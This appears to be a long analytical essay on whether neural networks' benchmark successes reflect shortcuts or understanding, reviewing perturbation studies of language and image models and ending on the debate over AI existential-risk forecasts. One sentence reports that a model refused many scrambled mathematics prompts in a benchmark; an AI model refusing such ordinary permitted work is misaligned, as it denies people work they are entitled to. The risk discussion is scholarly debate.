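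This does not completely rule out a weakness in the models. The filter may have removed the most tempting clauses along with the ambiguous ones. In one clause that remained, four of the boys are siblings of some of the girls, which would tempt hardly anyone to subtract. Some of the original errors were also plain mistakes. When a question asked what Liam should pay now and mentioned that prices were 10% lower last year, o1-preview took 10% off today's prices. Someone would have to test the other questions on people to find out how many were unfair.

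### Harder mathematics

In *MATH-Perturb* (2025), Huang, Guo and colleagues altered 279 of the hardest problems in MATH, a benchmark drawn from American high-school competitions. They gave each problem a simple variant, which the original method still solves, and a hard variant, which looks almost the same but needs a different method.

| Model | Original | Simple variant | Hard variant |
|---|---|---|---|
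| o1-mini | 94.3% | 95.0% | 78.5% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking | 92.5% | 91.0% | 78.1% |
| GPT-4o | 67.0% | 62.0% | 39.4% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 64.5% | 58.4% | 38.7% |
| MetaMath-13B | 21.2% | 7.5% | 5.7% |

MetaMath-13B's scores are consistent with memorisation. Some of the 279 problems came from MATH's public training set, and the model scored 32.3% on these but only 7.3% on their simple variants. On problems from the test set, it scored 5.2%, and 7.8% on their simple variants. The two best models did not show this pattern.

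All the models did worse on the hard variants, but Huang and colleagues had deliberately made these harder, as *Numerical Sensitivity and Robustness* (2025) also notes. The drop alone is therefore no evidence of memorisation, and the content of the wrong answers is better evidence. In one original problem, ten people sit at a round table and three are picked at random. The task is to find the probability that the three sit in a row. Ten of the 120 possible trios are consecutive, so the answer is 1/12. In the hard variant, the three present in order, and the second presenter must sit directly between the first and the third. This is true of 10 × 2 = 20 of the 720 possible orders, so the answer is 1/36.

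Claude 3.5 Sonnet sometimes treated the new condition as the old one and answered 1/12. It was right in half of 20 attempts, and Huang and colleagues attributed 30% of its mistakes to memorisation. They also inspected 20 errors on hard variants from each of two models, and attributed 40% of o1-mini's and 25% of Claude's to memorised methods. The samples are small, but they show a strong reasoning model using a familiar method where it no longer applied.

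*Robust Reasoning Benchmark* (2026), by Golikov, Opryshko and colleagues, later tested models on problems from the AIME, a difficult American mathematics competition. It scrambled the text in 13 ways but kept the mathematics the same. One method writes every second line backwards, and another alternates the words of two different problems. The prompt explains how to undo the change. GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro largely coped, while Claude Opus 4.6 refused many of the prompts. Open reasoning models lost up to 54% of their accuracy on average. Golikov and colleagues counted any answer that reached 32,000 tokens as wrong, so some of those models may have hit that limit while still decoding the text.

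*AIMO Interpretability Challenge* (2026) reports that frontier models still lose accuracy on altered versions of some olympiad-style problems, but it lists individual examples, which cannot show how common such failures are. *Measuring Stability and Failure Behavior in Language Models Under Structured Perturbations* (2026) cites earlier work in which performance on deductive problems dropped by more than 30% when researchers changed only the order of the premises.

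### Analogies in a scrambled alphabet

In 2023, Webb, Holyoak and Lu reported that GPT-3 matched or beat people on several kinds of analogy. One kind uses strings of letters. If a b c d changes to a b c e, then i j k l should change to i j k m, because the last letter moves forward one place in the alphabet.

Lewis and Mitchell suspected that GPT-3 had learned such puzzles, or at least the order of the alphabet, from its training text. They repeated the test with scrambled alphabets printed in the prompt. For example, if the alphabet begins x y l k w b f and x y l k changes to x y l w, then l k w b should change to l k w f. People still did well, but the GPT models did much worse. Lewis and Mitchell concluded that the models lacked the general ability that people have.

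Webb and his co-authors replied that the scrambled version also requires the solver to track each letter's position in an unfamiliar list, and that language models were bad at this for reasons unrelated to analogy. When Webb's team let GPT-4 write and run code, it solved the altered problems about as well as people did. Lewis and Mitchell had tried to rule out this explanation by checking that the models could name the next letter in a scrambled alphabet.

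Both results can be right. Even with code to look up positions, GPT-4 had to work out which rule the example followed, so it had some grasp of the analogy. Without the code, it could not reliably apply the rule to a new alphabet, whereas people could. As in base 9, the models seem to have had the parts of the skill but needed help combining them.

### The Tower of Hanoi

Another dispute concerns puzzles that researchers can make longer without changing the rules. In *The Illusion of Thinking* (2025), Shojaee and colleagues at Apple gave several of these puzzles to models that reason before they answer. One was the Tower of Hanoi, in which the player moves n disks from one peg to another, one at a time, and may never put a larger disk on a smaller one. The shortest solution takes 2ⁿ − 1 moves.

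The models solved small puzzles, but their accuracy fell to zero once the puzzles passed a certain size. Near that point they began to write less reasoning, although they had not reached their length limit. Giving them the algorithm hardly helped. Shojaee and colleagues took these results as evidence of a basic limit on the models' reasoning.

Alex Lawsen replied that the test did not separate the ability to reason from the ability to write out a long answer. A Tower of Hanoi puzzle with fifteen disks takes 32,767 moves, and at roughly ten tokens per move the full list would not fit within the models' token limits. When he asked for a program that prints the moves instead, models wrote correct ones. He also pointed out that some of the study's river-crossing puzzles have no solution, because six or more pairs cannot cross in a boat that holds three. The study had counted the models' failures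 on these puzzles as errors.

These objections are correct, but they explain only the failures on the largest puzzles. Ten disks need 1,023 moves, or about 10,000 tokens, which fit within the token limit, and the models were already failing at around that size. They also failed river crossings with only three pairs, which take 11 moves. The program is also weak evidence of reasoning, since the recursive solution to the Tower of Hanoi appears in many textbooks.

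However, a sudden collapse does not require a sudden loss of reasoning. Suppose a model gets each move right with probability 0.999, independently of the others. It then completes five disks with probability

0.999³¹ = 97%

and ten disks with probability

0.999¹⁰²³ = 36%

With 15 disks, a model that made occasional small errors would practically never finish. Such errors could therefore explain much of the pattern, though not why the models wrote less as the puzzles grew. A person working without notes would also make a mistake somewhere in a thousand moves.

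### Correct definitions and extra legs

Researchers can also leave the task unaltered and test whether a model applies a concept that it can define. *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models* (Mancoridis et al., 2025) describes cases in which models did not. In one, GPT-4o correctly explained the ABAB rhyme scheme, completed a poem with a word that did not rhyme, and then correctly said that the word did not rhyme.

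They argue that a few well-chosen exam questions are enough to test a person because people misunderstand a concept in a limited number of ways. Someone who defines a rhyme scheme correctly, for example, can usually recognise a rhyme. If models go wrong in other ways, we learn much less from their answers to the same questions. This is a good reason not to treat a correct definition as proof of understanding, but it is less clear that each failure shows the model lacked the concept. GPT-4o recognised its own bad rhyme, so at least in this case it had the knowledge and failed to use it while writing.

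The visual version of this test changes one detail in a picture of something familiar. Vo, Nguyen and colleagues added a fourth stripe to a three-stripe logo like that of Adidas, and extra legs to animals. *Vision Language Models Are Biased* (2025) reported that leading models averaged 17% accuracy when counting these features and tended to give the usual number. The models seemed to rely on prior knowledge of the object, much as earlier networks had answered "tennis" without using the photograph.

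Poor visual perception could produce some of the same errors as memorisation. If a three-stripe logo is altered to have four stripes and a model miscounts by one, it answers three or five, and three looks like a memorised answer. To tell the two causes apart, researchers need to compare these errors with errors on equally crowded pictures of unfamiliar things.

### What a fair variant needs

An altered task tests for memorisation only if it is otherwise as hard as the original. Wu and colleagues' comprehension checks help because they show whether the model understood the new rule. The best check is to give both versions to people, as Lewis and Mitchell did. If people do equally well on both and a model does not, extra difficulty is less likely to explain the model's drop, though the people and the model need comparable time and tools.

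The test also needs enough questions. Suppose a model scores about 90% on n originals and on n separate variants. The margin of error on the difference is roughly

2 × √(2 × 0.9 × 0.1 / n)

With 100 questions in each version, the margin of error is 8.5 points, which is larger than most of the drops that Mirzadeh and colleagues found from new names and numbers. A margin of 5 points requires about 290 questions per version. Matching each variant to its original reduces the number of questions needed, and repeated attempts help to separate occasional slips from questions that a model always gets wrong.

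Finally, a claim about language models in general needs evidence from current models. Wu and colleagues tested the March 2023 version of GPT-4, and the kiwi problem dates from 2024.

### Easy questions, asked again and again

*Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026), the newest large test, meets several of these conditions. It tested 18 models on 544 questions that most people find easy, such as how many mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. The questions form 136 families, each with one question and three close variants. Every model answered every question six times.

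The main score is the probability that a model gets all four questions in a family right four times each. If a model answered a question correctly c times out of six, the probability that four of those answers, drawn at random, are all correct is

C(c, 4) / C(6, 4)

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b things from a. Six correct answers give 1, but five give 5/15, or one third. Multiplying the results for the four questions gives the family's score, so a single slip in 24 answers costs it two thirds.

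| Model | Right on one try | Right on all 16 tries in a family |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 97.8% | 92.4% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 97.3% | 86.9% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 96.8% | 85.8% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 96.8% | 83.4% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 95.6% | 80.5% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 93.4% | 73.7% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 68.7% | 18.6% |

The top five average 85.8% in the last column. Kelly and colleagues conclude that the best models rarely lack the ability to do these tasks but do not use it consistently, because these models got at least one of 16 tries right in every family. This test is very easy to pass, since one correct answer to any of a family's four questions is enough. GPT-6.2 Astra had a 97.9% chance of answering an individual question correctly at least once in four tries and a 97.5% chance of answering it correctly all four times. Nearly all its errors therefore came from about 2% of the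 questions, which it got wrong almost every time. Across all the models, about half of the shortfall came from questions they always failed and half from questions they sometimes got right.

People's results were weaker than the title suggests. Working without tools, they answered the original question in each family correctly 90.8% of the time, less often than the best models. Kelly and colleagues did not test people on the variants or ask them to repeat a question. If people's errors were random, they would get 16 answers in a row right only 0.908¹⁶ = 21% of the time, so we cannot say that people are more consistent than the models.

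The questions are not a fair sample of easy tasks, because at least one earlier model had to fail each one. The objection to tests built from models' mistakes therefore applies, but it is weaker here because 16 of the 18 models came out after the researchers had finished writing the questions. The variants were also about as hard as the originals overall.

Few of the remaining errors look like memorisation. In 8% of wrong answers, the model solved the well-known version of a changed puzzle or accepted a false premise. Visual errors accounted for 73%, mostly misjudged positions and miscounted objects. Another model assigned each error a single cause, so it would probably have classed a miscount that matched the familiar number as visual.

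Raising Gemini 4 Carbon's reasoning effort from low to high increased its all-tries score from 55.1% to 97.5% on mathematical and rule-following tasks, but only from 66.8% to 69.9% on visual ones. People, by contrast, did best on the visual questions and worst on the mathematical ones in the larger pool from which Kelly and colleagues chose the final set.

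## Whether relying on a shortcut shows a lack of understanding

Kelly and colleagues concluded that today's best models usually have the ability to answer easy questions but do not use it consistently. Sceptics in the late 2010s judged earlier networks more harshly, concluding from their failures that the networks had never understood the task. Mitchell (2019) states this view clearly in *Artificial Intelligence Hits the Barrier of Meaning*, an essay that the New York Times first published in November 2018.

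The phrase "barrier of meaning" comes from the mathematician Gian-Carlo Rota, who wondered whether AI would ever break through it. Mitchell uses "understanding" to mean grasping the situations we experience. She writes that people can do this because they have common sense about how the world works and what others want, and because they can form abstract concepts and adapt them to new situations. By contrast, her phone transcribed "the bareheaded man needed a hat" as "the bear headed man needed a hat", and Google Translate rendered a pig's pen as *stylo*, the French word for a writing pen. She also cites Jia and Liang's decoy sentences, and programs that played a video game at a superhuman level but failed when the paddle changed position.

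She argues that a system that understands a task can cope when incidental features change, and that neural networks cannot. She concludes that their success came from something other than understanding.

The second premise fits some results better than others. BERT fell to chance on the balanced argument test and far below it on the difficult HANS items. But Beery and colleagues' wildlife network still recognised most of the cropped animals at new sites, so a sceptic would have to say either that it understood something or that understanding is all or nothing. Mitchell could accept the first answer, since she claims only that programs do not understand "in any humanlike way". Most of the dispute is about the first premise.

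### Meaning and training on text

Bender and Koller (2020), in *Climbing towards NLU* (natural language understanding), reached a similar-sounding conclusion without relying on test results. They define meaning as a set of pairs (e, i), where e is an expression and i is what a speaker intends to communicate with it, and understanding as working out i from e. They argue that a language model trained only to predict text has no way to learn how the two are paired, because its training data contains the expressions but not the intentions.

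Bender and Koller illustrate this with two English speakers stranded on separate islands, who exchange messages through an underwater cable. A clever octopus taps the cable, learns to predict the replies, and eventually takes one speaker's place. The octopus manages small talk well, and when the other speaker describes a coconut catapult she has invented, a generic reply such as "Cool idea, great job!" is good enough. But when a bear attacks her and she asks how to make a weapon from some sticks, the octopus cannot help, because it has never connected the words to things. GPT-2, a language model from 2019, generated the reply "You're not going to get away with this!" when Bender and Koller gave it a similar plea.

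Bowman accepts the argument under this definition of meaning, but points out that it implies nothing about how well a system would do on tasks carried out entirely in language. A translation program could have a detailed internal model of the world and still count as working without meaning, if it had built that model from text. Bender and Koller expect a text-only system to fail "a sufficiently sensitive test", but their argument doesn't imply a low score on any particular benchmark.

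Bender and Koller also cite BERT's failures on HANS and the balanced argument test as cases where it only appeared to reason. These failures do not support their theoretical claim about learning from text alone. BERT scored 100% on HANS after training on more labelled sentences, which gave it no contact with the world, so a lack of such contact cannot have caused the original failure. The argument does not apply to image classifiers, since they do not learn by predicting text. A person can therefore accept Bender and Koller's argument and reject Mitchell's, or the other way round. Bowman found that later papers often confused the two kinds of claim. One cited Bender and Koller to justify a new training technique, although a model trained with it would still learn from text alone.

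### Correct inference from the available evidence

Defenders of neural networks can reply to Mitchell that a feature is incidental only to someone who knows what the task is supposed to be. In Geirhos and colleagues' training pictures, position perfectly predicted the label, "star" or "moon". A learner that uses position after seeing only those pictures draws a correct inference from its evidence, and only the designer knows that position was not meant to matter.

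Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, extended this reply to errors on adversarial examples, which seemed the hardest to defend. An adversarial example is an input that someone has altered, usually too slightly for people to notice, so that a network misclassifies it. Mitchell considered these even more worrying than ordinary failures. Ilyas and colleagues suspected that the alterations worked by changing patterns that people cannot see but that do help predict the label.

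To test this, they chose a new class for each training picture. For a picture of a dog, the new class might be "cat". They altered the pixels very slightly until an ordinary network classified the picture as a cat, then relabelled it "cat". To a person, the result looked like a collection of mislabelled photographs. They trained new networks on this collection and tested them on unaltered pictures with the correct labels. They used CIFAR-10 and Restricted ImageNet, a version of ImageNet with fewer and broader classes.

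| Training pictures | CIFAR-10 | Restricted ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| Originals | 95.3% | 96.6% |
| Altered, with the new class chosen at random | 63.3% | 87.9% |
| Altered, with the same new class for all pictures of a kind | 43.7% | 64.4% |

The last row is the best evidence. If all the dogs are labeled "cat", a network that goes by visible features will learn to call dogs cats and so get normal pictures of dogs wrong. The networks instead got 43.7% of the CIFAR-10 test right, when guessing would give 10%, so they must have learned from the invisible patterns. With random labels, the alterations could also have made the pictures look slightly more like the new class. Ilyas and colleagues acknowledge that another researcher found a small effect like this, but it cannot easily explain the last row, where the visible features mostly pointed to the wrong answer.

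They also rebuilt the training pictures to keep mainly the features used by a network that resists such attacks. Networks trained on these pictures in the ordinary way became resistant too. The weakness therefore came at least partly from the data. It may also have other sources, since Ilyas and colleagues note that some adversarial examples do not use predictive patterns. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features* (2023) disputes their account after extending the question to networks that learn without labels.

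Buckner (2021), in *Black Boxes or Unflattering Mirrors*, goes further than the experiment supports. He suggests that people may fail to use these patterns only because their perception is less acute, and compares the patterns to the regularities that helped the program AlphaFold predict the shapes of proteins. But the normal test pictures came from the same sources as the training pictures, so a shortcut learned in training would work on them too. The patterns could be real properties of dogs or traces of how people photograph dogs and save the files, like the camera and compression traces that Stojnić and colleagues studied. Testing on pictures from a different source would help tell these apart.

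The reply from the data also answers only part of Mitchell's argument. It explains why a network learned a rule based on position, but even if that rule was a sensible inference from poor evidence, the network still could not recognise a star by its shape. The reply does undermine the stronger claim that networks cannot learn to do this, because this network's training did not require it.

### Whether a single word should predict the answer

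If a shortcut is a cue that the designer did not intend, researchers need some way to decide which cues are legitimate. In 2021, a year after proposing contrast sets, Gardner and a partly different team suggested a strict rule for language. Gardner, Merrill and colleagues (2021), in *Competency Problems*, hold that no single word should carry any information about the correct label:

p(label | word) = 1 / number of labels

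In film reviews, "amazing" usually signals praise. But a competent speaker would not judge a review by that word alone, because it can also appear in a sarcastic or negated sentence. Gardner and colleagues therefore count the correlation between the word and positive reviews as spurious, even though it is real. They concede that a system built only to classify reviews accurately should use it, but their rule is meant for testing whether a machine understands how language expresses an opinion.

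Real datasets break this rule easily. Suppose positive and negative reviews containing "amazing" are equally common, but the person collecting them discards a share r of the negative ones. The proportion of positive reviews among those that remain is

p = 1 / (2 − r)

If r is 10%, p rises from 50% to 52.6%. To see whether such a difference could be chance, Gardner and colleagues divide it by its standard error:

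z = (p − 0.5) / √(0.25 / n)

With 100 reviews containing the word, z is 0.5, which could easily happen by chance. With 10,000, it is 5.3, which almost never would. A larger dataset collected in the same way has more detectable artifacts because the bias stays the same while the random variation shrinks.

In SNLI, this test flagged many words whose correlations with a label were too weak for earlier methods to catch, such as "for" and "to", which were linked to the neutral label. The researchers then gave single words to ALBERT, a pretrained language model fine-tuned on SNLI. On average, it assigned a label 8 to 15 percentage points more probability when the word was among the 50 most strongly linked to that label than when it was among the 50 least. The researchers acknowledge that a one-word input is unnatural and may not show how the model treats the word in a sentence.

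Schwartz and Stanovsky (2022), in *On the Limitations of Dataset Balancing*, answer that balancing single words is not enough, and that balancing everything would leave nothing to learn. They use a training set of four phrases:

| Phrase | Label |
|---|---|
| very good | positive |
| very bad | negative |
| not good | negative |
| not bad | positive |

Each word appears once with each label, so the set satisfies Gardner and colleagues' rule. A model can still memorise the pairs, and it will then classify "not very good" as positive because it contains "very good". Balancing pairs of words too would leave nothing to learn from, because only the pairs in this set predict the labels. In general, if the longest text has n words, balancing every combination of up to n words removes all the information about the labels.

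Attempts at balancing have also had limited success. HellaSwag filtered out items that a model answered easily, and early systems scored 47% on the rest, but later ones reached 93%. The filtering had left a strong artifact, which T5 used to answer most of the questions from the options alone.

Schwartz and Stanovsky also object that balancing would remove knowledge that people rely on. In 2022, a sensible person asked to name the president of the United States would have said Joe Biden. But the answer was Donald Trump if the question was about 2019, and Josiah Bartlet if it was about the first season of *The West Wing*. Speakers leave most of the context unstated, so a listener needs a default answer. The researchers make an exception for social stereotypes, which they do not want models to use as defaults. They also accept that balancing reduces some spurious correlations.

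Schwartz and Stanovsky's proof about complete balancing is correct, but Gardner and colleagues asked only for single words to be balanced. The two sides also have different uses of data in mind. Schwartz and Stanovsky's objection is strongest for training data, because models have to learn defaults from it. A balanced test only stops a model from earning marks with the default alone, as VQA v2 did with its paired photographs, and does not remove the model's knowledge of the default.

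Understanding depends on whether a model gives up the default when the context overrides it. Someone who hears "amazing" will expect praise, but will change their mind if the next words are "that anyone finished watching it". Schwartz and Stanovsky tried a similar case on RoBERTa, fine-tuned to classify film reviews. In one test sentence, the writer said that "to my great surprise" the film was different from what they had expected. The model answered "positive" with 99.99% confidence, although the sentence does not reveal whether the surprise was pleasant. It had only "positive" and "negative" to choose from, so Schwartz and Stanovsky recommend letting models decline to answer. That would show whether a model has mistaken a default for a fact or is only making the best guess available.

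### Performance and competence

Psychologists face a similar problem when an infant or an animal fails a test. Firestone (2020), in *Performance vs. competence in human–machine comparisons*, borrows the linguist Noam Chomsky's distinction between competence, which is what a system knows, and performance, which is what it does when someone tests it. Babies drop their toys as if they knew nothing about gravity, but they stare longer at an object that floats without support than at one resting on a surface. They apparently know that unsupported objects fall, and drop things because they have poor control of their hands.

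Researchers can also use the distinction to confirm that an ability is missing. Chimpanzees raised among people do not learn to speak, but this may be because they have the wrong vocal tract, so researchers taught a chimpanzee called Nim Chimpsky sign language instead. He learned some signs and short phrases but never its grammar. This is better evidence of a real limit than a failure to speak would have been.

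Firestone applies the same reasoning to image networks. Some networks confidently label a meaningless pattern "crossword puzzle", which seems less absurd given that they must choose a label from a fixed list. When Zhou and Firestone gave people such patterns and a short list of labels, people tended to agree with the networks. In another experiment, researchers looked for alterations to pictures that would still fool networks after the pictures had passed through a model of the human retina. The altered cat pictures looked doglike to people too, and people classified them as dogs when shown them only briefly.

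Firestone's treatment of texture is less convincing. Networks trained on stylized pictures came to favour shape, and he concludes from this that ordinary networks could have used shape all along but were never required to. But retraining changes a network's abilities. An English speaker who could learn Mandarin does not already know it, and Firestone himself uses ignorance of Mandarin as an example of missing competence. Hermann and colleagues provide better evidence for his conclusion, because they found information about shape in networks without changing the networks' weights.

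Firestone accepts one failure as a deep difference between people and networks. Kim and colleagues trained nine convolutional networks to judge simple drawings. The networks could tell whether two shapes touched or one enclosed the other, but they were at or near chance in judging whether two shapes were the same, which people find trivial. The comparison passed Firestone's checks for unfairness, since people and networks had the same two answers to choose from and blurry human eyesight could not explain why people did better. But the difference is narrow, because it concerns one kind of judgement in one kind of network.

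Buckner objects that critics often compare machines with an idealised human. He calls this "anthropofabulation" and sees a precedent in studies that tested children on a familiar adult's lap but chimpanzees behind Plexiglas with strangers. Critics who say that people learn from far fewer examples than machines make a similar mistake when they count an infant's ten minutes with a toy as one example. At ten to twelve images a second, the infant sees 6,000 to 7,200 images in that time, and the brain may replay them many times during sleep.

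This helps explain why people cope better with unusual angles, but it does not fully answer Mitchell. Buckner explicitly sets aside the criticism that networks transfer poorly to very different tasks and stimuli, which is close to her main complaint. He also says he is not trying to prove that networks and people think alike.

*Anthropocentric bias* (2024) finds a double standard in research on language models. Researchers readily say that a model may succeed without real competence, but they are slower to accept that it may fail despite having it. *On Benchmarking Human-like Intelligence in Machines* cites evidence that extra demands in a task can hide a model's abilities. *On Evaluating Cognitive Capabilities in Machines (and Other "Alien" Intelligences)* warns of the opposite error, because a test that works well for people may be invalid for a system that can memorise answers or exploit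 shortcuts.

### Rats, students and the ability to recover

Shortcuts are also common in animals and people. Geirhos and colleagues describe rats that seemed to learn a maze by telling apart subtle shades of colour, which was surprising because rats have poor colour vision. The rats were smelling the different paints, and they lost the ability once the experimenters controlled for smell. Geirhos and colleagues also imagine a student, Bob, who memorises a chapter about Hannibal and does better in a multiple-choice exam than Alice, who cares about understanding history.

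These examples are only a limited defence of the networks. We conclude that the rats could not distinguish the colours and that Bob does not understand the history, but not that rats can learn nothing about mazes or that Bob is incapable of understanding Hannibal. If we treat networks the same way, relying on a shortcut is evidence that a particular network lacks a particular skill, provided its performance collapses without the cue.

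A sceptic can reply that people can usually rely on something else when a shortcut fails. Geirhos and colleagues note that people recognise objects faster in their usual setting, but are much less affected than networks when that setting is missing. Decoy sentences and scrambled alphabets also hurt people's performance much less than that of the models tested, and the people did not need retraining.

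This is the best evidence for Mitchell's first premise, with two qualifications. Recovery can take time, and people who saw rotated objects for only 40 milliseconds did about as badly as the networks. Recovery also depends on experience. People have seen chairs from every side, whereas ImageNet networks had learned mostly from conventional photographs. CLIP, whose training pictures were more varied, lost much less accuracy on ObjectNet, but CLIP models trained without drawings did badly on drawings. Nobody knows how well a person would recover if their visual experience had been as narrow as ImageNet.

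### Evidence that could settle the matter

Experiments can partly settle whether a network lacks a skill or merely fails to use it, because we would expect different results in each case.

| Test | If the skill is missing | If the network has the skill but does not use it |
|---|---|---|
| Examine the inner layers | no usable trace of the intended feature | the feature is present, and changing it can change the answer |
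| Give a few new examples | little improvement, or a new shortcut | rapid improvement, including on other kinds of item |
| Ask many variants | errors wherever the cue misleads | occasional errors on items it usually gets right |

Studies of the inner layers suggest that several image networks had abilities they did not use. Hermann and colleagues found shape information there, and other work showed that retraining only the last layer made networks much better at recognising birds on the wrong background. Such results need careful interpretation, because a classifier trained on a network's activity can pick up information that the network never uses. Bender and Koller accept that researchers have found grammatical information inside language models, but add that the choice of method can affect the result.

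The number of new examples matters because a large set can teach the skill from scratch. A single worked example made GPT-4 reliable at adding in base 8, which suggests that it already had the skill. BERT needed thousands of new sentences to master HANS, and in one version of the experiment it only exchanged one shortcut for another. BERT's results look more like learning a skill, or failing to learn it, than like using one it already had. A useful control would be to give the same examples to a network without the earlier training and measure how much it improves.

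Consistency across variants is the easiest of these to measure in current models because it requires no access to their weights. On *Humanity's First Exam*, GPT-6.2 Astra's errors were concentrated in a few questions that it almost always got wrong. Occasional lapses cannot explain that pattern, so it probably lacked something it needed to answer those questions. If its errors were like those of the other models, the problem was most often in reading the picture. It answered the other questions correctly almost every time, even when they were repeated or their details were changed, as Mitchell's first premise would lead us to expect from a system that understands them.

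## From shallow benchmark scores to low estimates of AI risk

Doubts about whether networks understood their tasks also shaped a debate about how dangerous AI might become. In *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom had argued that machines much more intelligent than people could plausibly cause an existential catastrophe. Several prominent AI researchers replied that such fears were premature. Taken together, their texts contain an argument that leads from shortcuts to low risk:

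1. Networks owe their high benchmark scores to shortcuts.
2. They therefore do not understand what they are doing.
3. More data and larger networks will not change this.
4. General or superhuman AI is therefore a long way off.
5. The possibility that it causes a catastrophe therefore deserves little attention now.

Few of these researchers made the whole argument, and several reached its conclusion without mentioning shortcuts.

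### Who argued what

Mitchell came closest to the full argument in her 2018 essay. Besides Jia and Liang's decoy sentences, she cited research showing that image-recognition programs failed after changes in lighting and filtering that do not trouble people. In one study, adding a small elephant to a picture of a living room made programs misclassify other objects in it. She thought that deeper networks and larger datasets alone were unlikely to produce understanding. She was also "certain" that forecasts of imminent human-level AI would fail, including a prediction by Shane Legg of DeepMind that AI would pass human level in the mid-2020s.

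Mitchell considered the brittleness of AI systems a danger in itself, because people would trust them too much and give them too much autonomy without knowing their limits. She ranked this danger above that of superintelligence.

In her 2019 essay *We shouldn't be scared by 'Superintelligent AI'*, Mitchell answers Stuart Russell, a computer scientist who had imagined a superintelligent climate-control system that lowers carbon dioxide levels by getting rid of people. She argues that general intelligence cannot exist without common sense, values and social judgement, so a machine intelligent enough to do this would know better. She admits that she cannot prove this, and the essay cites no shortcut evidence. She also puts general AI "many decades, if not centuries" away.

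The psychologist Gary Marcus made the most detailed case that larger networks would not be enough. His *Deep Learning: A Critical Appraisal* (2018) also cites Jia and Liang, but it relies more on his own 1997 experiment. He trained small networks to repeat binary numbers, using only even numbers. They could repeat other even numbers but failed on every odd one. Given 15 (1111 in binary), for example, they answered 14 (1110). Every training number had ended in 0, so the networks had apparently learned to end every answer with 0.

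That rule is a shortcut like the star-and-moon network's use of position, and no training example contradicted it. Marcus concluded more broadly that deep learning had no general way to handle cases outside the range of its training data, so general AI would also need other methods, such as programs that manipulate symbols. He gave no date for general AI, and he mentioned apocalyptic fears only in passing, writing that for now they seemed like science fiction.

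The roboticist Rodney Brooks based his case on a distinction between performance and competence. Brooks (2017) points out that if a person tells us a photograph shows people playing Frisbee, we assume that they also know what shape a Frisbee is and whether anyone can eat one. A program that produces the same caption knows none of this. Brooks had made the same distinction in *Mistaking Performance For Competence Misleads Estimates Of AI's 21st Century Promise And Danger* (2015). He cites no shortcut studies, and his point does not depend on them, because a program that recognised Frisbees by exactly the intended features would still be unable to answer questions about eating them.

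Oren Etzioni, then head of the Allen Institute for AI, relied on expert opinion. In 2016 he asked 193 fellows of the AAAI, a professional association for AI researchers, when "we will achieve Superintelligence". According to AI Impacts' *Etzioni 2016 survey*, 80 replied. None expected it within 10 years, 7.5% expected it in 10 to 25 years, 67.5% after more than 25 years, and 25% never.

Andrew Ng, then chief scientist at the Chinese company Baidu, compared worrying about evil superintelligence to worrying about overpopulation on Mars. His reason, given in an answer on the website Quora, was that nearly all the economic value of deep learning came from training on labelled examples, and that the supply of labels was limited.

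Only Mitchell and Marcus, then, drew on shortcut evidence. Refuting the inference from shortcuts to low risk would leave the other researchers' reasons untouched.

### The forecast about larger networks

A test can show that a particular model used a shortcut or lacked a skill. Such failures are only indirect evidence that more data and larger networks will not help, because that claim is a forecast about models nobody has built yet.

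Evidence against the forecast soon appeared. BERT came out in the same autumn as Mitchell's essay, and by 2019 pretrained models had halved the error rate on Jia and Liang's decoys. Bowman gives another example from the Winograd schema, a test of common sense in which a model reads a sentence like "The trophy doesn't fit into the bag because it is too large" and must work out what "it" refers to. On one version with few training examples, BERT did slightly worse than chance, while DeBERTa, a later model with a very similar design, scored 96%.

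In a 2020 article, *How to know if artificial intelligence is about to destroy civilization*, Etzioni made his position easier to check by naming four developments that would serve as warnings, like canaries in a coal mine: AI that formulates its own learning problems, human-level driving, an AI doctor, and a substantive conversation on a rich topic. When he told Amazon's assistant Alexa that his trophy was too large for his carry-on bag, it could not suggest what to do. Until the warnings appeared, he wrote, Ng's comparison with Mars was entirely correct. A critic on the forum LessWrong answered the article point by point.

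By late 2026, ordinary chatbots can discuss almost any subject at length, so Etzioni's warning sign for conversation has appeared. It is harder to judge whether the AI doctor has arrived. Chatbots can answer many medical questions, but the doctor Etzioni described would also interview patients, consult colleagues and cope with unexpected situations.

The other two canaries have not clearly died. Driverless taxis carry passengers in several American cities, but only within set areas. Models can help plan research, but people usually still choose the learning problems. By Etzioni's own test, however, one dead canary is enough to reject Ng's comparison.

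Ng's reason is also no longer convincing, because language models learn mostly by predicting the next word of ordinary text, which needs no labels. Ng had named learning without labels as a promising direction and said that nobody could predict when a breakthrough would come.

Mitchell was right that human-level AI would not arrive by the mid-2020s, if "human-level" means able to do everything people can. In 2026 the best models still failed a few of the easy questions in *Humanity's First Exam*. But they answered more of those questions correctly than people working without tools did, only eight years after Mitchell described programs that a few irrelevant words could fool. That progress makes "many decades, if not centuries" hard to defend, though it does not show when general AI will arrive.

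Mitchell and Marcus can both reply that this progress did not come from size and data alone. Developers also train current models to reason before answering, and many models can write and run programs, which are symbolic tools of the kind Marcus recommended. This is a fair defence of their literal claims, but it does not support a low estimate of risk, because developers can add such tools to a network without first solving the problem of understanding.

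### From a distant date to a low priority

Even if general AI is decades away, it does not follow that people can ignore its dangers. Dafoe and Russell made this point in 2016 in *Yes, We Are Worried About the Existential Risk of Artificial Intelligence*, their reply to Etzioni's survey. Etzioni had treated anything more than 25 years away as beyond the foreseeable horizon. By that reasoning, they wrote, we should also ignore catastrophic risks from climate change. Russell had answered "more than 25 years" in the survey and was still worried.

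Etzioni did not ask his respondents about danger, but Bostrom had asked highly cited AI researchers, and more than half of those who answered saw at least a 15% chance that human-level AI would be bad on balance or catastrophic. Dafoe and Russell also recalled that in 1933 the physicist Ernest Rutherford dismissed the idea of extracting energy from atoms as "moonshine", less than 24 hours before Leo Szilard thought of the nuclear chain reaction. This case shows that an eminent expert can be badly wrong, but not how often this happens.

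In an interview with Inverse, Etzioni accepted that malevolent AI was a reasonable thing to think about over 50 to 100 years. His disagreement with Dafoe and Russell was therefore largely about when to start preparing. Waiting is safe only if

time from the first clear warning to dangerous AI ≥ time needed to prepare

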